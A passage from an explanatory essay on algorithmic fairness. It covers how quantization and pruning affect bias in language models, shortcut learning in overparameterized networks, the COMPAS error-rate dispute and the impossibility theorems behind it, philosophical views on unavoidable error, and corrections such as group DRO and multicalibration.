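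Suppose compression reduces a model's accuracy from 50% to 30% on common facts and from 20% to 16% on rare ones. The model is still more accurate on common facts, but it has retained only 60% of its accuracy on them, compared with 80% on rare facts. Wu and colleagues found higher retention on rare facts in almost every combination of model and method on one of their two question sets. The differences were small with most forms of 4-bit quantization. When pruning removed a fixed number of weights from every small block, retention on rare facts was 23 to 40 percentage points above the overall figure, and retention on common facts was 4 to 14 points below it. The pattern was less consistent on the other question set.

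The few rare facts that a model has learned may be unusually easy ones, which would make them more likely to remain after compression. A rare fact is also not the same as a person from a rare group. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that compression removes rare patterns first.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun referred to. With one 3-bit method, this tendency rose by about 6 percentage points for male examples and fell by about 4 for female ones. Neither shift was visible in the overall score, which hardly changed.

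Other tests use questions that give too little information for an answer, so the right answer is "unknown". For example, a question might describe an old and a young person and ask which is forgetful, without any evidence about either. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, put 12,148 such questions to three models, five times each. For the questions to which the original model never gave a stereotyped answer, the table shows how often quantized versions gave at least one.

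| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

These rates can only rise from zero, so random variation in the answers contributes to them, but the 8-bit results suggest that it contributes little. Phi-3.5-mini, which is about half the size of the other two models, had the highest rate at 3 bits. Its size may not be the reason, because its developer also trained it differently.

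Quantizing the models to 3 bits reduced their average share of "unknown" answers from 76% to 63%. Rath and Maliakkal suggest that quantization weakened the models' learned ability to withhold judgement, and that the models fell back on stereotypes from their original training text. This failure differs from being unable to express a minority's pattern, because the models had already learned the stereotypes and had then been trained not to rely on them.

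The same researchers studied pruning in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026). Removing half of Mistral-7B's weights raised its share of stereotyped answers from 28% to 52%, while a standard measure of how well it predicts text worsened by only 3.5%. Pruning Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini by the same method and amount left their shares almost unchanged, at about 6% and 14%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a compression method safe for one model will be safe for another.

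A broader study, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025), found milder effects. It used 13 benchmarks and found that quantization slightly increased stereotyping and unfairness in generated text, in broadly similar ways across demographic groups. The size of the effect again depended on the model. On questions that gave too little information to answer, one 3-bit method raised a Llama model's bias score from 3.8 to 13.0 but left a Qwen model's at 2.2. The language models in all these compression tests had at most about 14 billion weights, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

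### When larger models do worse

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) present the strongest evidence against the idea that larger models are fairer. They trained models of many sizes and recorded each model's worst-group error, its error rate on the group where it performed worst.

One task was again to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are the rarest group. The other used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The researchers weighted the examples so that each combination of hair colour and sex, or of bird type and background, counted equally.

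| Model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, small | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The large models had a lower average error on new cases than the small models, so anyone comparing only averages would have chosen them. They classified every rare training example correctly but did much worse than the small ones on new examples from the same groups.

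Sagawa and colleagues argue that the large models learned a shortcut and memorised the exceptions. A shortcut is a feature that usually goes with the right answer but isn't what makes it right, such as the water behind a bird.

Suppose the background matches the bird in 2,700 of 3,000 training images. A model could also use the bird's shape, which is harder to judge and gives the right answer for 80% of the images in every group. A small model cannot memorise individual images. If the 300 exceptions have the same total weight as the other 2,700 images, the background is right for only half of the weighted data, so the small model does better by using shape.

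A large model can fit every training image using either the background or the bird's shape. It has to memorise 300 exceptions if it uses the background and 600 if it uses shape. Training tends to produce the solution that needs less memorising, which here is to use the background. Memorising the exceptions doesn't help the model classify new images, so it will be wrong about new birds on unusual backgrounds. If the training set contained 1,500 exceptions to the background instead of 300, using shape would need less memorising, and the large model would learn to use it.

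### Why extra weight on rare cases does not help

To prove a version of this argument, Sagawa and colleagues studied a linear model with one true feature, one shortcut and a large number of random features. The random features act as a fingerprint for each training example. The model can correct its answer for one example by putting weight on that fingerprint, with almost no effect on the others.

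Many rules fit the training data perfectly, and in this setting training leads to the one with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Each memorised example adds to that sum. For some constants a, b and c, the proof shows that

smallest sum for a rule that uses only the shortcut ≤ a + b × number of exceptions

smallest sum for a rule that uses only the true feature ≥ c × number of training examples

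The second sum grows with the whole dataset because the true feature is noisy and misjudges some examples in every group. If exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut needs smaller weights. The full theorem also covers rules that combine the two features. It shows that a large enough model can have a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a model without the random features can keep it below a quarter. This result requires extreme conditions, including at most one exception in about 2,000 examples and a shortcut that is almost free of noise. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't establish that it is common.

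The theory also explains why giving rare examples more weight failed in the large models. Weighting changes which training errors matter most when a model cannot avoid them all. In the linear setting, once a model can classify every training example correctly, training leads to the same rule whatever the weights.

Removing common examples changes the result, because a model that uses the true feature then has less to memorise. The researchers deleted CelebA photos at random until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large model trained on these photos had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best model trained on all the photos with weighting. In simulated data, larger models also had lower worst-group error once the researchers removed the shortcut or made the groups equal in size.

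Their explanation may not cover every case. It assumes the shortcut is less noisy than the true feature, and they acknowledge that a model might also prefer a shortcut because the true pattern is more complicated.

### Pretrained models

Larger models had higher worst-group error when Sagawa and colleagues gave rare groups extra weight. With ordinary training, the worst-group error was high at every size, over 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Developers often use ordinary training because they do not know which examples belong to which group.

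*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) studied ordinary training with more kinds of model. Some had been pretrained on another large dataset, and others started from random weights. Larger pretrained models had consistently lower worst-group errors on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. (The shortcut in MultiNLI is that sentences containing words such as "never" are usually contradictions.) On Waterbirds, replacing an 18-layer network with a 152-layer one reduced the worst-group error by about 18%.

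Increasing model size had no clear benefit or harm on CelebA or for models that started from random weights. A 2026 benchmark of image models also found no reliable gain from size.

The memorisation argument suggests why pretraining might matter. In the bird example, a model that used shape misjudged 20% of the images, so it had to memorise 600. If a larger pretrained network already recognises birds well and misjudges only 5%, it has to memorise only 150, fewer than the 300 exceptions to the shortcut. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the lack of improvement in models that started from random weights, which could learn what a bird looks like only from the skewed data.

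Even where larger models helped, they did not close the gap. In their experiments, an ordinarily trained model correctly classified only 39% of the worst group on Waterbirds. An earlier method that uses group labels to minimise the worst group's error directly had reached 85%.

### Larger language models

For large language models, the evidence on size is mixed. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, cite some studies in which larger models showed less social bias, especially after training to behave well, and others in which they showed more. Their own tests of 19 models suggest that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question.

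The researchers asked each question in two ways. One version might ask whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, then separately whether it should hire James, while the other would ask which of the two it should hire. Neither version gives any information about their qualifications. For the first, the researchers measured how much more often a model answered yes for one group than for the other, and for the second, how much more often it chose one group.

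Most models treated the groups similarly when asked about one person at a time, but often had strong preferences when they had to choose between people. These preferences grew with model size. Models tended to choose women in scenarios where being chosen was a benefit and attributed toxic statements overwhelmingly to men, so the preferences did not always favour the traditionally advantaged group. When the question contained enough information to determine the answer, the two ways of asking gave similar results.

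A lender or hospital that uses a language model to rank people therefore cannot rely on testing it with questions about one person at a time. But these results do not measure worst-group error, because the questions had no correct answer. A larger model may make fewer mistakes about a minority and also have stronger preferences when the evidence does not settle the question. The models also came from several developers and differed in more than size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

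### Room to learn and room to memorise

The results for blond men are a useful test because two of the studies used the same photos. Hooker and colleagues' full network missed 63% of blond men, and pruning raised this only to 68%. Sagawa and colleagues gave each group equal weight in training, and their smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Hooker's full network therefore had enough capacity to recognise most blond men but had not learned to do so, which left it little accuracy on them to lose when it was pruned.

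The lender's first model class, by contrast, lacked capacity, because no rule in it was best for both groups. The theorems about simple rules and limited model classes also concern models that lack capacity.

A larger model may still not learn the better rule. Suppose the lender's new model can fit all 1,000 records perfectly. If it relies on card history alone, it has to memorise 130 exceptions. Combining card history with the rent record reduces that to 100, and the 30 exceptions avoided are all in group B. If B supplied only 10 of the 1,000 records, the figures would be 103 and 100. Training might then favour card history alone, because adding the rent record would make the rule more complicated and avoid only three exceptions.

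Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data, which can help or harm a rare group. In experiments by Cunningham and Delany, strong regularisation stopped a network from learning a group's pattern. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, it lowered the worst-group error of large models trained with extra weight on rare groups, because the models could no longer memorise every exception.

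A developer can often tell which problem a model has by checking each group separately for underfitting and overfitting. A larger model may help a group that the current model underfits, unless noise in the features is causing the underfitting. If the current model has instead memorised the group's training examples, a larger model is unlikely to help unless it also starts with better features.

Another check is to train a larger version of the model. If the group's error drops on both training and new examples, the first model probably lacked capacity. If it drops only on the training examples, the larger model has used its extra capacity to memorise them.

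## Can a decision be unjust when the model makes no avoidable error?

Suppose the labels record the right outcome, the training data is large and representative, and the model predicts as well as its features allow. It will still be wrong about some people, because people with the same features can behave differently. If these mistakes affect one group more often, no better model using the same features will remove them. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether this disparity is unjust.

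### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that many American courts consult when deciding bail, sentences and parole. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10 on the risk of committing another crime. Its questionnaire covers prior arrests, crime among friends and family, work, housing and personality, but not race (Hedden, 2021, *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*).

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new offences over the next two years. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

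| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |

The overall error rates were similar, 36% for Black defendants and 33% for white defendants, but the kinds of error differed. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher score. Among those who did, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

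Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a higher score was about equally reliable for both groups. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV). Other researchers found that COMPAS was also roughly calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

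ProPublica and Northpointe were each right by their own measure, and both sets of percentages come from the same table. ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had a higher score, while Northpointe counted how many of the people with a higher score reoffended.

The scores did not mean exactly the same thing for both groups, since 35% of Black defendants with low scores reoffended, compared with 29% of white defendants with low scores. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing mistake had left too many reoffenders in the two-year records. This inflates the base rates and the PPVs but has little effect on the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

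*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows how a difference in false positive rates leads to unequal punishment. Suppose everyone with a score above a cutoff spends a year in jail and everyone else goes free. Among people who would not reoffend, the average time in jail then differs between groups by one year times the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about 2.6 months longer in jail on average.

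Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

### Why the two measures conflict

Northpointe could not have satisfied ProPublica by adjusting the tool a little. Let p be a group's base rate, here the share who reoffend. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity for the false positive rate, FPR:

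FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Take two groups of 1,200 people, a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Correctly flagged | 390 | 312 |
| Wrongly flagged | 260 | 208 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
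| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A court could keep the PPVs equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, but Chouldechova calculates that the tool would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. The court could instead equalise both error rates and let the PPVs differ. If the false positive rate were 33% and the false negative rate 37% in each group, 67% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 55% of flagged white defendants. Chouldechova thinks the second option may be better in some cases.

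Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

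The reason is fairly simple. If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of those who do not. Then

p = px + (1 − p)y, so y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

Suppose a risk score is calibrated in two groups, so that the average score in each group equals its base rate. If people who have the outcome score 0.6 on average, people who don't have it average 0.40 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.27 in a group with a base rate of 0.4. Both averages can be the same in the two groups only if prediction is perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone else.

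The theorem assumes that the institution knows the true risk for every combination of features, so more data or a larger model would not help. Features that brought prediction closer to perfect would, though. Even meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to human judges who estimate probabilities.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but they don't guarantee that an informative score will do so. A court could meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score would be useless for telling people apart.

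The base rates are open to question because Broward County's records show arrests and charges, not crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI statistics for 2015. If both groups reoffended at the same rate of 60%, but the police caught 85% of the offenders in one group and 65% in the other, the recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, as in Broward County. Nobody knows how much of the recorded difference arose this way. The rest of the dispute is about what fairness would require if the whole difference were real.

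### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a court should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same cut-off to everyone. The cut-off depends on the costs. If detaining a defendant costs society c and preventing a crime is worth b, detention is worthwhile when

risk × b ≥ c, or risk ≥ c/b

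If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%.

Under this rule, false positive rates will usually differ between groups whose risks are distributed differently. To equalise them, the court would have to release some people with a risk of 55% in one group or detain some with a risk of 45% in the other. Those people could complain that the court had treated them differently from others with the same risk. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) uses the Broward data to show that meeting common fairness criteria can substantially reduce public safety.

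A false positive rate also depends on who else is in the group. If the Broward police had arrested another 1,640 or so Black residents for trivial offences, and all of them had received low scores and not reoffended, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 23%. Nobody who was wrongly flagged would have been better off. Equal false positive rates are therefore not enough to show that a court is treating people well. But the original gap may still be a sign of injustice, because false positive rates may be informative when the police have not manipulated them.

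Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that a single cut-off can serve each community's interests. Most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so the people who benefit when a court detains a dangerous defendant tend to live in the defendant's community. If the harms and benefits of detention stay within communities and are about the same for everyone, the cut-off that is best for society is also best for each community.

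This is an argument about totals, though. Detention harms a defendant who would not have reoffended, while other people benefit. The community's overall gain is a reason for the policy, but it may not satisfy the person in jail. The assumption of equal costs is also doubtful, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that it can fail. For instance, detaining a Black defendant may do more social harm than detaining a white one, which might justify different cut-offs. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept exceptions when a decision affects other people, as when a diverse student body benefits everyone at a college.

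Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, makes the more basic objection that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from what is best for the decision maker, such as the highest profit. A lender that maximises its profit is then unbiased by definition, regardless of how its decisions affect inequality. Kasy wants researchers to measure how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. This objection applies less to Corbett-Davies and Goel when they count social costs, but somebody still has to decide which costs to include.

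Their approach can also require a court to use information that many people would rather exclude, such as a defendant's sex. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, and men with the same score more than 60% of the time. Women with a score of 7 were about as likely to reoffend as men with a score of 5. A single cut-off on these scores would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016.

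Calibration alone would not protect people from discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the score is calibrated by race. The bank can still use it to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. These refusals are avoidable errors, since the bank could have used better information, but a calibration test would not reveal them.

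### What we should believe and what we should do

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that Northpointe's measure, equal predictive values, concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge should do.

The right action depends on the harm a mistake would do, as well as on what one believes. In one of Hellman's examples, a woman finds a bat in her house, and her baby may have been near it. The baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but the doctor recommends treatment because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable if Bill sues him, but vote to acquit him in a criminal trial, because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful finding of liability.

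According to a traditional legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and only these errors count, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

However, this calculation has the same form as Corbett-Davies and Goel's rule, which also sets the cut-off according to how bad each kind of error is. The difference between belief and action therefore does not by itself favour equal error rates over equal cut-offs. Equal predictive values also matter indirectly for action. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means a higher risk in one group, a decision maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently by group.

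Hellman argues that a test is not unfair to a group merely because it is less accurate for that group. Suppose an exam is less accurate for men because it gives good grades to some men who don't know the material. Well-prepared men lose the chance to stand out from them. But if nobody looking at the grades knows who is a man, well-prepared women lose the same chance. Both may have a complaint about the exam, but the men can't complain that they were treated worse than the women.

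Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, rather than requiring equal error rates. In the Broward data, this ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The difference suggests that someone gave less weight to needlessly detaining a Black person than a white one, but a court that weighed the errors identically could produce the same figures if the groups had different base rates. Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. It may indicate biased data or a tool that adds to an earlier injustice.

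This position is more defensible than requiring equal error rates, but it does not settle whether a decision can be unjust when the model makes no avoidable error. If an investigation finds that the data is sound and the errors are unavoidable, that removes the first suspicion but not the second, because accurate data can record the effects of past injustice.

### Hedden's coin-flipping case

Hedden tries to settle the matter with an example in which nobody could suspect any injustice. Everyone in a population receives a coin at random, and each coin has a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The best possible method is to read the label and predict heads if the chance is above one half. Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

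| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The method makes twice as many mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to predict. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could improve on it. Hedden considers eleven proposed statistical criteria of fairness, and the method violates all of them except calibration within groups. The violated criteria include equal predictive values, which Northpointe relied on. The rooms have equal base rates, so the usual explanation for conflicts between these criteria, unequal base rates, doesn't apply.

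Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness. The logic is hard to fault, because one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not always require it. The argument also refutes the idea that a difference in unavoidable error is always unjust. Hedden accepts that violations may still be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration may not be enough to make an algorithm fair.

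Hedden's example is hard to extend from rooms to races. Hedden acknowledges that room membership has no history of oppression and does not affect anybody's coin. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a published reply argues that the example therefore does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. The criteria could be necessary for some of the most common systems, even though they may not be for all.

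The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several arguments that support this reply. Grant points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A reliable borrower from a poor neighbourhood may have no way to show the lender that they are reliable. If the lender uses all the evidence it has and still rejects them, it could not have avoided the error, but the lack of evidence may itself result from injustice. Lazar and Stone argue that an institution reinforces such injustice if it accepts a model that works less well for a disadvantaged group when it could improve the model without unreasonably burdening others. Their argument therefore applies most clearly to errors that someone could still avoid, perhaps by collecting better features.

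Hu questions calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps. Everyone belongs to many groups, and unless a score is perfectly accurate, it cannot be calibrated for all of them. The Broward scores were roughly calibrated by race but clearly not by sex, so a score of 7 meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants as groups, but not for men and women. Anyone who requires calibration still has to say which groups matter, and Hedden's rooms example does not settle that.

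Hedden also separates predictions from decisions. A fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision, and the best remedy may then lie outside the model. Hedden compares this to a congestion charge, which takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. A city might do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes than to abandon it. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, similarly wants reformers to move from formal to substantive fairness.

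How a score is used can even change who has a complaint about it. If a high COMPAS score leads to jail, Black defendants suffer because they have more false positives. If the same score leads to free job training, a false positive gives someone help they did not need, and white defendants miss out more often. The errors are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from error rates alone whether anyone has been wronged.

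### What justifies the difference in treatment

Most of these positions share the principle that like cases should be treated alike, but they differ on which cases are alike. ProPublica treats two people as alike if neither goes on to reoffend, while Corbett-Davies and Goel treat them as alike if they have the same risk given the available evidence.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes do not have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. This principle helps clarify the disagreement about bail, because its implications depend on what justifies detention. If detention is justified by the crime a person would actually commit, everyone who would commit none should have the same chance of staying free, whatever their race, so the false positive rates should be equal. If detention is justified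 by the risk that a judge can see at the time, people with the same risk should have the same prospects, and the false positive rates may differ.

The second answer is easier to act on, because no judge knows who will reoffend. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and questions the common assumption that both conflicting measures capture something important. If only one does, the mathematical conflict between them is not a moral dilemma. But the first answer explains why a gap in false positive rates still seems troubling. The false positives are people who have done nothing to deserve detention, and a court can blame the model less when its estimate of their risk is more accurate.

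An unavoidable difference in error is not unjust in itself, as the coins show. The argument that it is unjust is much stronger when earlier injustice has made a group's members look riskier or harder to judge, when a mistake does them serious harm, and when the institution could achieve its aim with less harm. For example, a court might send reminders about court dates instead of detaining people who are likely to miss them. A table of predictions and outcomes shows none of these facts.

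### Objections that do not depend on error rates

Some complaints would remain even if every group had the same error rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Creel and Hellman about people whom every institution turns away. Someone wrongly refused by one lender can try another, but if all lenders use the same tool, or tools trained on the same data, that person may be unable to borrow anywhere. On this account, the unfairness is the exclusion from an important opportunity, not the mistake itself. A lender's unavoidable mistakes might then be tolerable when other lenders make different ones, but unjust when all the lenders refuse the same people.

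Other objections concern how an institution reaches its decision. Some philosophers think it unfair to judge a person by statistics about a group. Eidelson allows such generalisations if the decision maker also considers how a person's own choices set them apart from the group. Citron argues that some decisions require a process in which people can challenge the result and be heard. Even a very accurate tool could fail to meet these conditions. But human decision makers are not necessarily fairer. Albright found that judges were more likely to override bail recommendations based on risk scores and impose cash bail when defendants were Black than when they were white.

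Demographic parity, a statistical criterion that ignores errors, requires the same share of each group to receive a given prediction. COMPAS fails it because 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants had higher scores. Hedden points out that even a perfect predictor would violate this criterion whenever base rates differ between groups, and says most experts reject it for this reason. Chouldechova thinks it suits jobs and college places, where the law may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

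Even so, fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences in risk. Eva considers it a natural intuition that treating two groups as equally risky is unfair if one is in fact riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of airport security, where all passengers have their bags scanned although some are more likely to carry something forbidden. Many people would think it less fair to search only the riskier passengers. However, airport security differs from bail because a scan inconveniences each passenger very little, and a court cannot detain everyone.

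People's intuitions about such cases differ, so what seems fair to most people cannot settle them. But the public has a say in how much each kind of mistake should count. Hellman writes that the high standard of proof in criminal trials reflects society's judgement that convicting an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go free. A legislature could similarly decide how many needless detentions it would accept to prevent one crime. However, if most voters belong to the group with fewer false positives, their view is weak evidence of what a court owes the other group.

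## Which corrections suit which cause

Some corrections prevent errors, while others only move them to different people or replace one kind with another. The table pairs common problems with corrections that suit them. Its last column shows when developers need to know who belongs to which group, because this can determine whether a correction is legal.

| Problem | Correction | When group membership is needed |
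|---|---|---|
| The learner passes over a rule that would serve the group | More weight on the group, or group DRO | Training |
| The group has too few examples | More examples, or varied copies of existing ones | Collecting and testing |
| No rule in the model class fits the group | A richer model class | Testing |
| The groups need different rules | Group-specific terms | Every decision |
| The features say too little about the group | New features, or human review | Testing |
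| The same score means a different risk in each group | Calibration by group, or multicalibration | Every decision |
| One kind of mistake is too common in the group | A separate cut-off | Every decision |
| The label measures the wrong thing | A new label | Testing |

Developers should rule out a flawed label first, because most of the other corrections only make a model better at predicting the label it already has.

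### Weighting the sample

If the model class contains a rule that serves a group well but the learner does not select it, giving that group's examples more weight may be enough to correct the problem. In the lending example, the learner switches to rule 2 once each group B record has more than 1.5 times the weight of a group A record.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets the weights automatically. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a penalty for errors, over everyone. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is served worst:

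minimise over f: max over g of E[loss(f(x), y) | group g]

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) raises the weight of the groups with the highest loss after each training step, so the next step puts more emphasis on reducing their loss. In the lending example, the worst group's error rate is 40% under rule 1 and 15% under rule 2, so group DRO selects rule 2.

Group DRO, which minimizes the highest error rate of any group, works badly when one group's errors are unavoidable. Suppose nobody can predict repayment in group B with an error rate below 30%. The highest error rate is then 30% whether group A's is 5% or 30%, so minimizing it doesn't require serving group A well. Group DRO also depends on the model making errors on the training examples. Like other kinds of weighting, it has little effect on a large neural network that fits every training example, unless developers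 restrict the network.

### Changing the model

Weights cannot help if every rule in the model class fails the group. The developers then need a richer class, like the one that let the lender combine card history with the rent record. If they know which people need a different rule, they can add group-specific terms instead. In a linear model with one feature, this gives

score = β₀ + βx + b(γ₀ + γx)

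where b is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. Everyone shares the terms with β, and the terms with γ adjust the rule for group B. Morgenstern and Roth's toy example had a feature that meant the opposite for the minority. If x is +1 or −1, β is 1, γ is −2 and the other terms are zero, the score is x for the majority and −x for the minority, which is right for both.

The model can estimate γ only from group B's examples, so it can easily overfit if the group is small. Penalizing large values of γ keeps B's rule close to the shared one until there is enough evidence to depart from it. Separate models for each group lack this safeguard.

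If noise causes the gap, only new features can reduce the errors for the worse-served group, and they must be informative about that group. More credit card records would do little for people who have never had a card. New features can also do harm if they make group membership predictable and the model is trained on prejudiced labels, as in the admissions study.

### Changing the output

Developers can also leave the model alone and change how they use its scores. To calibrate by group, they check how often the outcome occurred at each score in each group, using cases that were not in the training data, and replace the score with that rate. In the first section's example, this would lower the scores of the smaller group's ten applicants from 0.8 to 0.4 and raise the others to about 0.84. But ten people are too few for a reliable estimate. If the true rate is 40%, the rate in a sample of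 ten will typically be off by about 15 percentage points.

Multicalibration extends this to a long list of groups that may overlap, such as women, older people and older women. For every group S on the list and every score v, it requires that

|share of people in S with score v who have the outcome − v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The computer searches for a group and score that break the condition, shifts those people's scores by the difference, and searches again. If the people concerned make up a share m of the data and their scores were wrong by d on average, the shift reduces the mean squared error by m × d². That error cannot fall below zero, so the search must end as long as it ignores very small sets of people. With little data, though, the method may adjust scores to fit chance patterns. Someone also has to decide which groups go on the list.

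Using a separate cut-off for each group can correct for a score that corresponds to a different risk in each group, as COMPAS scores did for men and women. It can also equalise error rates, but this means treating people with the same risk differently.

In either case, a new cut-off cannot improve a score that ranks people badly. The lender's rule 1 refuses 72 people in group B and does not distinguish the 36 who would repay from the 36 who would not. If the lender approved 24 more of them, it would gain about 12 reliable borrowers and 12 defaulters. The false negative rate would fall from 60% to 40%, but the false positive rate would rise from 10% to 40%. Using the rent record lowers the false negative rate without such a rise in the false positive rate.

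The system can also abstain and pass uncertain cases to a person, as in the tests by Cooper and colleagues. This helps if the reviewer can get information the model lacked, for instance by phoning a landlord. It does not help people for whom the model makes wrong predictions with high confidence, because nobody reviews their cases. Review also takes time, so a group whose cases are often uncertain will wait longer for decisions.

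### Narrowing the gap by making everyone worse off

Another common approach adds the gap itself to the training objective:

average loss + λ × error gap

A larger λ puts more weight on equalising the groups. But the gap between groups can shrink even when the model gets worse for both. Suppose a model recognises an attribute in 90% of the women who have it and 80% of the men who have it. A second model that recognises it in 75% of those women and 70% of those men has half the gap but misses more cases in both groups.

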